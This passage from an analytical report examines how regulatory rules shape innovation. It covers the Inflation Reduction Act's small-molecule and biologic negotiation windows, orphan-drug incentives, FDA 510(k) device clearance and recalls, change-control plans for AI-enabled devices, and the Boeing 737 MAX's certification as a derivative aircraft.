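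Congress had not changed the gap by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate's *EPIC Act of 2025* (2025) would lengthen the small-molecule window to match the biologic one, starting with prices for 2028. As of June 2026, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to a committee in March 2025, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket (*EPIC Act of 2025*, 2025). President Trump's April 2025 executive order told the health department to work with Congress on delaying negotiation for small molecules. The department can't make the change alone because the law sets the periods. CMS's June 2026 proposal kept them at seven and eleven years, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *CMS issues first proposed rule for the IRA's Drug Price Negotiation Program* (2026). CMS made the programme's rules permanent in November. Two weeks later, LaPointe's *Republicans contend with lack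 of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress* (2026) reported that drug pricing reform remained stalled.

### Trials of approved cancer drugs

Two widely quoted estimates of the Act's effect have drug industry backing. The first, *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), comes from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research group that drug companies fund. The NPC counted 4,820 company-funded trials of approved cancer drugs that began between July 2014 and June 2025. The average number of trials starting each month was 40.7% lower for small molecules and 36.3% lower for biologics after the Act passed in August 2022 than before.

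To isolate the effect of the shorter window, NPC used the change in biologic trials to estimate how small-molecule trials would have changed with an equal window, a method called difference-in-differences. By this estimate, the shorter window reduced small-molecule trials by 3.4 a month. The monthly averages below are back-calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

| Trials started per month | Before the Act | After the Act | Fall |
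|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 23.6 | 14.0 | 9.6 (40.7%) |
| Biologics | 17.1 | 10.9 | 6.2 (36.3%) |

The number of small-molecule trials started each month fell by 3.4 more than the number of biologic trials, mostly because it was higher to begin with. If it had fallen by the same percentage as the biologic number, it would still have dropped by 8.6, which is 2.4 more than the biologic drop. Only the remaining difference, about one trial a month, reflects a steeper percentage decline, and it left small-molecule trials about 7% below where the biologic trend would have put them.

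The Act may have caused some of the large fall that both groups share, since biologics eventually face negotiation too. But the way NPC chose its sample also lowers the recent totals. The study counts a trial only if the FDA had approved the drug by March 2026, and drugs in recent trials have had less time to win approval. For example, it leaves out a 2024 trial of a drug that will be approved in 2029. Even if companies had started trials at a constant rate, the count would have dropped toward the end.

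The drop in government-funded trials suggests that lost profits weren't the only cause of the decline. Among approved drugs for all diseases, company-funded trials fell by 36.6% and government-funded ones by 28.3%, although negotiated prices give public agencies no obvious reason to run fewer trials. If the government decline reflects the background trend, company trials fell to only about 12% below the level that trend would predict. NPC objects that the government decline isn't statistically significant once the analysis allows for an existing downward trend. But with fewer than 20 such trials a month, the test could easily miss a moderate drop.

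Earlier trends seem a less likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of molecule, since NPC found no significant evidence that the two had diverged before the Act. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the cancer study, used the same basic design with data up to August 2024. It came from the same organisation, so it isn't independent confirmation. NPC describes its findings as not causal.

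In a January 2026 *Health Affairs* study, So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University and two colleagues took a broader approach, examining clinical trials worldwide whether or not the drug had been approved. By NPC's account, they found that total trial activity was stable but that companies with drugs subject to negotiation started fewer trials. NPC argues, fairly, that so broad a count can hide an effect limited to a few exposed drugs. But if research had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing, one would also expect a stable total and fewer new trials at the exposed companies.

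### Investment in new drugs

The second estimate comes from Gassull, O'Loughlin and colleagues (2025), who work with the consultancy Vital Transformation. Their paper, *Inflation Reduction Act*, traced investments in 161 products in early clinical trials at American companies worth up to $2 billion. Seven drug companies, including Merck and Eli Lilly, funded the study together with the advocacy group We Work for Health. Total investment in small molecules fell by 68%. By 2024, based on seven months of data, biologics attracted about ten times as much money as small molecules.

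Funding for biologics rose in 2023 and 2024 mainly because of three investments of more than $1 billion each. The median investment, which such deals barely affect, fell almost as much for biologics (55%, from $45.6 million to $20.6 million) as for small molecules (58%, from $14.7 million to $6.2 million).

The comparison's timing is another problem. It begins in September 2021, when sponsors introduced the bill, eleven months before it became law and before anyone could know its final terms. Investors were then coming out of a pandemic boom in biotechnology, and in March 2022 the US central bank began raising interest rates. Higher rates reduce the present value of sales a decade away, so they make almost any early drug project less attractive. But they don't readily explain a shift from pills to biologics, because a larger share of biologics' value comes from later years.

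Gassull and colleagues have a better argument than the 68% figure. They divided investments by the share of a disease's patients who are over 65 and therefore likely to be on Medicare. Investments in small molecules shrank significantly for diseases where that share is above 59%, but not for diseases with younger patients. Biologics showed no such difference. A general fall in funding wouldn't naturally produce this pattern. In one version of the test for small molecules, the result is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0488). In another, it is well within the threshold, and the estimated reduction is about half. An independent team should repeat the analysis with more products, since a few large deals can still affect the results in a sample of this size.

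*Inflation Reduction Act "Pill Penalty" and Small-Molecule Innovation*, a 2026 conference abstract by Baser, Rodchenko and Yuce, also reports a fall of about 68%, but it assembles existing data and shouldn't count as a second measurement. It also includes surveys of two groups that would profit from a longer window: 77% of investors said that the shorter window discouraged small-molecule research, and 87% of drug executives reported changing their research or launch plans.

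Researchers outside the industry have mostly looked for a fall in total investment and found little. *The Inflation Reduction Act’s Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments*, the journal version of the Vital Transformation work, quotes economist Rena Conti's 2024 Senate testimony that there was little evidence of a meaningful decrease in venture capital for new drugs. The Congressional Budget Office wrote in December 2023 that it saw no evidence of a systematic fall after August 2022 in the pharmaceutical share of venture capital, a measure that excludes the effect of the general slump in venture investment. Gassull and colleagues reply that early-stage drug funding had been growing faster than other venture funding and fell behind it once the bill appeared.

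CBO also predicted that the Act would reduce the number of new drugs by about two in its first decade, five in the second and eight in the third. Together these are about 1% of the roughly 1,300 new drugs expected over the three decades. CBO did not predict which kinds of drug would be lost, so its estimate is compatible with a noticeable shift away from small molecules.

Investors also had reasons to prefer biologics before the Act. In the data from Vogel and colleagues, the median biologic had earned a discounted $9.0 billion worldwide after nine years, compared with $4.1 billion for the median small molecule. An earlier analysis they cite found that biologics cost about as much to develop as small molecules and succeeded more often in trials. The Act widened this advantage, and on the present evidence it has probably shifted some investment away from pills for older patients, but much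 less than 68%.

### Drugs for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 has had much longer to show results. Besides the seven-year window, it gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials in rare diseases, though Congress later cut the credit to a quarter. The window increases what a successful drug earns, while the credit makes the trials cheaper even if the drug fails.

Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) examined new clinical trials across a large set of rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act led to a significant and lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but no lasting increase for the rarest. A company needs enough patients to recover the costs the Act doesn't cover, and seven years without competition are worth little if hardly anyone buys the drug. Yin attributes the response to the tax credit, so the study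 is weaker evidence about exclusivity than about the Act's incentives as a whole.

The limit of 200,000 patients also gives companies a reason to define diseases narrowly. In a second paper, *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), Yin found that the Act drew research toward rare subdivisions of common diseases as well as rare diseases. A company might seek approval for a drug to treat one genetic type of lung cancer, for example, and qualify for benefits that a drug for all lung cancer would not receive.

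Some of this slicing has a biological basis. Crizotinib, which the FDA designated as an orphan drug, works on lung cancers with particular gene changes and would do little for most other lung cancer patients. The FDA tries to separate such cases from opportunistic ones by asking why the drug would be unsuitable for everyone else with the disease. But the company supplies most of the answer and has little reason to look for wider uses before it applies.

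The Inflation Reduction Act gave orphan status another use by exempting drugs for a single rare disease from price negotiation. A drug approved for a second rare disease could lose the exemption, so the law discouraged follow-on research that rare-disease patients might want. Congress changed the exemption in 2025. According to Hogan Lovells, starting with prices for 2028, a drug can treat several rare diseases and stay exempt, and its seven-year or eleven-year waiting period before negotiation starts only when it stops qualifying.

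The change removes one distortion but creates another, because companies now have a stronger reason to test a drug in rare diseases first, and those with a profitable orphan drug have a reason to put off testing it in a common disease. Suppose the FDA approves a biologic for a rare disease in 2024 and for a common one in 2030. Negotiated prices could have applied from about 2037 under the old rule, which counted from the first approval, but could apply only from about 2043 under the new one, which counts from the loss of orphan status.

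### The price of a longer window

Lengthening the small-molecule window to thirteen years would cost Medicare about $10 billion over a decade, according to a preliminary CBO estimate reported by Axios (2025). KFF calculated that 13 of the first 25 drugs selected for negotiation would not yet have been eligible under the longer window. Those 13 accounted for $61 billion of the $91 billion that Medicare's drug benefit spent on all 25 in the periods used for selection, before rebates.

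The number of drugs that the $10 billion would save depends on the model. Gassull and colleagues estimate that, under current law, companies will forgo about 26 drugs between 2026 and 2035, and that equal windows would reduce this to about 21 or 22. That is roughly $2 billion for each drug saved. They summarise the change as a 20% increase in approvals, but their figures show a fall of about 20% in the number of drugs lost. CBO expects the entire negotiation programme to prevent only about two drugs in its first decade. On that estimate, removing one part of the programme could save at most two drugs in that decade, at $5 billion or more each, although more of the benefit would come in later decades.

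Congress could equalize the windows without lengthening either one by moving negotiation for biologics up to nine years. This would remove the incentive to favor biologics and save money, but it would also reduce the reward for developing them. Vogel and colleagues make no recommendation, but point out that the later date for biologics limits Medicare's savings and may widen an existing gap in revenue.

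China's government negotiates large price cuts on drugs in exchange for insurance coverage, which brings the drugs many more buyers. In *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared trials of the kinds of drugs subject to negotiation with trials of vaccines, which the policy didn't affect. They found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year, with larger effects for more novel drugs. American companies can't expect the same gain in sales, because Medicare already covers most of the drugs it selects for price negotiation. But the result shows that a price cut need not push companies toward safer, more familiar projects if the market grows enough to make up for it.

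### Reshaping products to qualify

Companies can respond to an exclusivity window by changing the product, commonly by launching a slightly different version before copies of the old one arrive. *New York v. Actavis*, a 2015 decision by a federal appeals court, concerned Namenda, an Alzheimer's drug that patients took twice a day. Its maker introduced a once-daily version with much longer patent protection and planned to withdraw the old one before generic copies went on sale. Pharmacists could not automatically substitute those copies for the new version, so patients who had switched would probably have stayed with it. The court upheld an order that kept the old version on the market.

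Drug companies have used the same tactic in response to Medicare negotiation. Medicare generally treats every dose and form of a company's drug as a single product, so a new tablet strength doesn't restart the wait before negotiation. But a combination of two active ingredients used to count as a separate drug. Several infused cancer drugs now come in versions that nurses can inject under the skin because they contain hyaluronidase, an enzyme that helps fluid spread there. The enzyme counted as a second active ingredient, so the injection got a new eleven-year wait. Gardner (2026), in *Medicare drug price rule may target under-the-skin cancer immunotherapies*, called the result a "loophole".

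For a biologic first approved in 2015, negotiated prices could apply from about 2028. If the company won approval for an injectable version in 2025, that version could avoid negotiated prices until about 2038. A company that moved most patients to the injection in time would escape much of the price cut, even though both versions treat the cancer with the same ingredient.

Medicare closed this route in November 2026. Under the final rule, a drug with added hyaluronidase counts as the same product as the original if the enzyme creates a new formulation and allows a new way of giving the drug, according to The Priority Review's *CMS finalizes Medicare drug price negotiation rule for prices effective in 2029* (2026). More than 50 members of Congress from both parties had asked the agency to drop the change, Fox News reported in *Trump CMS faces bipartisan pushback over Medicare proposal* (2026).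 They argued that it would discourage companies from developing improved treatments, because these would face price negotiation almost as soon as the FDA approved them.

The lawmakers have a point, because an injection can spare a patient hours at an infusion centre and still needs its own trials. But thirteen more years of unregulated prices is a large reward for changing how patients receive a known drug. That is longer than the window for a new small molecule, and the law that created the twelve-year window for biologics expressly rules out a new window for such a change. The June draft of the Medicare rule also left companies a similar option, because two drugs sold together in one package would still count as a separate product. The agency said only that it would monitor the practice.

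## The easier approval route for medical devices that resemble old ones

Under American rules, a company has to prove far less before selling a medical device if the device resembles one already on the market.

A 1976 law extended the FDA's oversight to medical devices, which the agency sorts into three classes by risk. Makers of most Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, only have to register with the agency. Most Class II devices, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, need clearance through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. Most Class III devices, which carry the highest risks, need premarket approval.

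### Proving safety or proving resemblance

To get premarket approval, a company has to show with clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The company first tests the device in the laboratory and then in patients. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 devices that the FDA had given priority review and found that the main trials lasted a median of three years. After the trials, the company applies to the FDA. The FDA checks that the application is complete, reviews it, sends questions and sometimes consults a panel of outside experts before deciding.

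The 510(k) route replaces most of this with a comparison. The company chooses a predicate, a device already legally on sale for a similar purpose, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. If the technology differs, the company has to show that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions. Laboratory tests are usually enough for this. The FDA then clears the device or finds it not equivalent. It found devices not equivalent in under 5% of its decisions on those submitted in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026).

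A device without a predicate falls into Class III automatically, even if its risks are modest. Since 1997, makers of such devices have been able to ask for a lower class through a third route, called De Novo. If the FDA agrees, other companies can later use the device as a predicate.

The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The consultancy Emergo by UL counted the authorizations.

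| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Authorized in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 3,238 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 27 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 41 |

About 98% of the devices in the table came through 510(k). (The count leaves out the many low-risk devices that need no review.)

The FDA took an average of 144 days to decide on 510(k) devices submitted in fiscal year 2024, including 69 days spent waiting for companies to answer questions. For premarket approval without an expert panel, the average was 320 days, including 149 days of waiting. These figures include applications that the FDA turned down. Devices authorized in the first half of 2026 took an average of 156 days through the 510(k) route and 599 days through premarket approval, though a few very slow cases raised the second average, according to an analysis by the investment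 bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026).

The fee for premarket approval is 22 times the 510(k) fee, but fees are a small part of the burden. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which the average cost of meeting FDA requirements was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval. Compliance therefore costs about three times as much with premarket approval. By the ratios used earlier, that favours familiar devices only if novel ones cost less than about three times as much to develop. The threefold figure is approximate, because the survey is from 2010 and relies on companies' own reports of their costs.

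The strict route also has discounts for modifications. Once the FDA has approved a Class III device, its maker can file a supplement to change it. The fee is $44,571 for some minor design changes, $95,510 for more significant ones and $509,386 for changes that need substantial new clinical evidence. The FDA approved 2,210 supplements in 2025, compared with 41 original applications, but these totals alone don't show that the fees caused the imbalance.

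### The first device of its kind waits longest

Comparing companies that face the same formal requirements gives better evidence about direction. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first device of each new type with later devices of the same type, all high-risk and on the premarket approval route. The first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review, which implies waits of roughly 28 months for a first device and 21 for a later one.

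Stern estimates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. In an earlier version in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which used approvals from 1977 to 2007, the delay uses up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. Drugs show no such penalty in a study that Stern cites, where the second drug to enter a market waited about a week longer than the first.

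Stern used the FDA's product codes to test whether pioneers take longer to review because their technology is unfamiliar. Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, had been on the market for years when the FDA created a new code for models with a modified design, such as two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The agency already understood how defibrillators worked, yet the first device under a new code still waited longer. Across heart devices generally, once Stern accounted for whether a device was first in its code, knowing whether the technology was new did not improve predictions of review time.

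The delay therefore seems to come from not knowing what an application should contain. A pioneer has to work out with the FDA which tests to run and what results would be good enough, and followers can then copy what it did. The pioneer pays for a precedent that its rivals use for free, much as a drug company would if it validated a surrogate endpoint on its own.

Approval times fell by about 40% after the FDA published objective criteria for assessing a type of device, according to Stern's abstract for a 2014 conference. A summary from the Smith School of Business puts the saving at about 6.1 months, based on nine types of device. Some of that saving may reflect the FDA's growing experience, since the agency is more likely to write guidance for devices it has learned to assess. If the FDA publishes guidance after the first device is approved, only later applicants save time, which makes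 going first even less attractive by comparison. To help the first applicant, the agency would have to publish its criteria before anyone applies.

Small companies have the most to lose from a long and unpredictable wait, because they may run out of money. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that they made up only 6.9 to 17.2% of device pioneers in Stern's data, compared with 36.4 to 54.5% of drug pioneers. Devices and drugs differ in many ways besides regulation, so the comparison can't show how many small companies the wait deterred.

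Small companies are common on the De Novo route, though. In fiscal year 2025, 81% of De Novo applicants qualified as small businesses, compared with 51% of 510(k) applicants, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. The FDA may define small businesses differently from Stern, and De Novo devices carry less risk than those Stern studied. Still, small companies evidently bring unfamiliar devices to the FDA when they can avoid the full cost of premarket approval.

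### What happened when the FDA lightened the rules

Parker Rogers studied cases in which the FDA moved an existing type of device to a lower class, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear. The FDA moved these lenses from Class III to Class II in 1994, nearly a decade after it first decided to, which let their makers use the 510(k) route. Rogers links the change to the rise of the Acuvue brand and to a lens patent worth an estimated $930 million.

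The FDA made 12 such moves from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Rogers left out moves that companies had petitioned for, because companies may petition when they already have new products planned. The paper compares each device type that moved with types that had similar records but stayed in their class, with devices for similar ailments, and with types that the FDA moved later. A second set of comparisons covers devices that went from Class II to Class I and so avoided almost all review.

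| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by about 140% or more | Up by 62%, not significant in the preferred comparison |
| Companies entering for the first time | Up by 600% in FDA submissions | Up by 72% in patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down by 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Down in most comparisons |

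The 600% increase in new companies starts from a very low base, about one company per device type every ten years. The rise in patents is more informative, since the average type had eight a year before the change. Later inventors also cited the new patents two to three times as often as earlier patents, and investors valued them about twice as highly.

Companies with the least experience of the FDA responded most, increasing their submissions of new devices by about 850%, compared with about 50% for those with the most experience. Knowing how to get through a review appears to give established companies an advantage, and they lose some of it when the review becomes simpler.

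Rogers found no change in similar device types that remained in their old class, so the lighter rules apparently increased research in the affected types without drawing it away from the others. Some money could still have come from less closely related areas, where the comparison wouldn't show it.

All the devices were established types, and Rogers notes that the results concern improvements to existing technology. They show how strongly a heavy review can suppress such improvements, but not how many entirely new kinds of devices a lighter review would lead companies to develop. Stern's results suggest that there would be some.

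The safety results need more careful interpretation, partly because the FDA chooses to reclassify devices that it already considers relatively safe for their class. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the total number of serious events didn't change consistently, but the study's preferred comparison suggested a sizeable rise in hospitalizations. Matthew Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discussed an earlier draft, described these results as mixed and "somewhat noisy". With only 12 device types, the study could miss a real increase in harm. It also doesn't adjust injury counts for the number of patients who used the devices, because too few of the 12 types could be matched to insurance claims.

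After the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71%, even though companies no longer had to show the FDA anything before selling them. Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits. In the 1990s a company could often defend itself in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared its device, and it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Large companies improved safety the most because they have more to lose in court, while small ones can go bankrupt instead of paying. When the FDA stopped reviewing some devices in 2015, their makers had already lost the defence, and safety didn't detectably change. If this explanation is right, regulators who lighten a review can expect safer products only where injured people can sue and collect damages.

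The effect of moving a device type to a lower class also depended on its age. In Rogers's estimates, moves from Class III to Class II tended to worsen outcomes for types that had been on the market for less than about 30 years and improve them for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the dividing line was about 63 years. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to a limited number of device types, and in one version of the test for Class III to Class II moves, the effect of age missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.076). The pattern makes sense, though, because doctors and engineers need time to discover how a device can fail. More than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old.

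### The family tree of a hip implant

The FDA can lighten requirements deliberately by reclassifying a whole type of device. The 510(k) route can also lighten them without anyone deciding to, because a device that the FDA cleared by comparing it to an older one can become the predicate to which the next device is compared.

In a hypothetical series of implants, each is slightly thinner than the one before, and the FDA compares each new implant with its predecessor. If each change raised the chance of failure within ten years by a twentieth, the first would turn a 4% risk into 4.2%. Ordinary laboratory tests and small trials would not detect a difference of that size. After 15 such changes, the risk would be more than 8%, even though every implant was nearly as safe as its predecessor. Aircraft makers who derive new models from old ones can accumulate changes in a similar way.

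The best-known example is DePuy's ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it through 510(k) in July 2008. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, which normally requires premarket approval, but some high-risk types already on sale before the 1976 law could keep using 510(k) until the FDA formally required that approval.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's predicates, the predicates of those predicates, and so on. The family tree contained 95 devices. Companies can claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as whole ones, so a new hip can combine a cup that resembles one predicate with a ball that resembles another, even if no patient has ever received the two together. The oldest ancestors in such a tree predate the 1976 law, and the FDA had never assessed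 many of them for safety or effectiveness. A clearance therefore means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate, whose own safety may be unknown.

The paperwork behind a clearance can be very thin. A summary of another hip system, made by Biomet, describes the technology as similar or identical to that of its predicates and lists "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing (FDA, 2004).

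DePuy began recalling ASR cups in March 2010, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DePuy ASR 300 Acetabular Implant, 58 mm* (2010). National registries, which follow patients after joint surgery, had shown that people with metal-on-metal hips needed repeat operations much more often than doctors had expected, as Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* reported. Ardaugh and colleagues urged the FDA to require premarket approval for these hips, and the agency did so in 2016.

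Premarket approval might not have stopped the ASR XL. Many hip implants fail only after several years, so a trial of a few hundred patients might have ended too soon to reveal the problem. The case was also chosen because the implant failed, and many good implants probably descend from equally long chains of earlier devices. To find out whether a long chain predicts failure, researchers need to study devices that succeeded as well as those that failed.

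### Do faults pass from one device to the next?

A company can use even a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. Two studies published in January 2023 examined what happens when companies do this.

Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), examined the 156 devices on the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause grave harm or death. (For devices themselves, Class I means the lowest risk.) The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the 156, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as matched devices without one (95% confidence interval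 3.6 to 11.4), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined a much larger sample of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4% of them, counting both Class I recalls and the less serious Class II recalls. A device that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall risk 9.3 percentage points higher than one whose predicates had none. That difference equals about 80% of the average risk, which is much smaller than the sixfold difference for the most serious recalls.

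Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices that cited many predicates, which fits the worry about combining parts from different sources. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, perhaps because people had had more time to find the older device's faults.

Neither study proves that faults passed from predicates to their successors. A company with poor quality control may keep making faulty devices, whichever predicates it cites. Some kinds of device are also harder to make safely, which would lead to more recalls in both generations.

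Kadakia, quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), called the use of recalled predicates a "loophole", and co-author Joseph Ross argued that Congress should close it. A ban might prevent few recalls overall. Only 0.8% of the devices in the larger study, or about 280, cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused all the added risk, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. But a ban could matter more for the most dangerous faults, since 44% of the Class I cases with known predicates in the smaller study had a recalled one.

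Most recalled devices came through the 510(k) route, as its critics often point out, but nearly all devices come through it. The route's share of recalls is therefore weak evidence about its safety. Suppose the FDA authorizes 980 devices through 510(k) and 20 through premarket approval, and companies later recall 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. Companies would then have recalled 98 510(k) devices and 4 of the others. The 510(k) route would account for 96% of recalls even though its devices were half as likely to be recalled.

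The 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues report is a true recall rate because it is the share of all devices in the sample that were recalled. To judge the easier route by this figure, we would need the same rate for devices that went through premarket approval. Even then the comparison would be unfair, because those devices are inherently riskier.

### The case for keeping the easier route

Researchers who documented these problems still defend the route. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who co-authored the larger study, said that 510(k) "energizes innovation and competition" and asked for more guidance on risky submissions, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023).

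Part of the defence is that small improvements are worth having. If a company had to run a three-year trial to improve a catheter's coating, it might keep selling the old coating, and patients would go without the better one. Rogers found that companies invented more when 510(k) replaced premarket approval for established devices, and that the growth was especially large in areas such as catheter delivery and coatings.

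Stricter testing has benefits too. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing before sale. The comparison suggests that the stricter American requirements gave doctors valuable information, but the requirements also raised the cost of entering the market and delayed products. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much doctors still have to learn about a device, which is usually less for a new version of a familiar one.

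This is close to Gans's argument for familiar designs. If patients have used a predicate safely for 20 years, that is evidence about a device that closely resembles it. The argument works only if regulators act on what they learn, and they disregard some of the most useful information when they let companies cite recalled devices. Requiring predicates to have a good safety record would preserve most of the route's advantages. A related problem arises under the EU's rules for AI models when a developer compares a new model with an older one that it considers safe.

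### Approving changes to AI devices in advance

AI software strains the 510(k) system because developers want to update it often. The FDA has authorized over 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to Emergo by UL, nearly all through 510(k). A 510(k) clearance doesn't require a company to test the software on new patients as they arrive for care. Devices that lacked such testing were more likely to be recalled, as Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reported.

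A company normally needs a new 510(k) when it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its program every three months could therefore have to file four submissions a year, pay a total of about $115,000 in fees, and wait an average of nearly five months for each submission.

In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan along with the device, and it has three parts:

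- a description of the changes the company expects to make
- the method it will use to develop and test each change, including the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. For instance, the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The company would specify in advance which scans to use for testing and how many cases of bleeding the program must detect. If the retrained version passes, the company can release it straight away. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

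These plans make foreseeable modifications much cheaper but do little to reduce the cost of adopting a new architecture, because a company can seldom describe one in enough detail before building it. They therefore widen the cost gap between incremental and novel systems. The FDA still reviews the planned changes before the company makes them, so a lower burden doesn't have to mean less scrutiny.

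Congress also barred companies from using a version modified under the plan as the predicate for another device. They can use only the version that the FDA originally cleared, so they can't build a chain of predicates out of updates that the FDA never reviewed.

How much a single device can worsen through updates depends largely on how the company sets the pass mark. If each version may detect one percentage point fewer cases than the last, ten updates could take a program from detecting 95% of cases to 85%. With a fixed minimum of 94%, it could never lose more than one point, however many updates it had.

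## The Boeing 737 MAX and the cost of certifying a new aircraft

Aircraft makers can also get a new aircraft approved by modifying an old one. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as the twelfth derivative of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

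Much of what follows comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but it quotes many internal Boeing documents and the official accident investigations.

### Which safety standards a modified aircraft must meet

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. A company that modifies a certified design can apply for an amended type certificate, which extends the old approval to the new version. It needs a new certificate only if the changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost the whole aircraft again, according to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

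Safety standards tend to get stricter over the decades, so the FAA needs a rule about which ones apply to a modified aircraft. An old version of the rule, which appears in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), generally let the manufacturer choose between the standards in the original certificate and the current ones. The FAA tightened the rule in 2000. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) cites a trend toward fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. The old rule's leniency may have encouraged that trend, but so may the ordinary cost of designing an aircraft.

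The current version, known as the changed product rule, is in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. A change, and any area it affects, must normally meet the standards in force when the company applies. The company can use older standards in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the current standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

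A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, a safeguard missing from the predicate comparison used for medical devices. When a feature is so unusual that current standards don't cover it, the FAA sets special conditions, which gives companies a reason to avoid calling a feature "novel".

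The MAX still had to meet some modern standards. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous generation, the 737 NG, and in July 2012 the FAA ruled that the MAX as a whole was a significant change. Current standards therefore applied to the changed areas unless the FAA granted an exception.

One exception was for cockpit alerts. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, a Boeing employee acknowledged that the 737's alerts wouldn't meet the current standard and warned that complying would bring considerable cost, a risk of delay and more pilot training. Boeing planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the safety gained. The presentation included a request for help from finance staff on "how to structure our cost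 story". The FAA accepted the argument.

A completely new aircraft could not have used this exception, which exists only for changes to certified designs. Boeing also told the FAA that it wanted to keep the cockpit consistent with other 737s. This consistency may improve safety, since a pilot who flies an NG and a MAX on the same day could confuse two sets of alerts.

### Pilot training as a second cost

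The FAA also decides how much training pilots need before they can move from one version of an aircraft to another. It divides this training into five levels, from A to E. Level A can mean just reading a bulletin, Level B can be a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training for the MAX. The course the FAA eventually approved took about two hours.

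Simulator training would have been slow as well as expensive. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines, which had 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots, had one. If that simulator could train ten pilots a day (an invented figure), the airline would need 420 days to train them all. Airlines bear the expense and delay, but both make the aircraft less attractive to them, so the manufacturer has a strong reason to avoid the need for simulator training.

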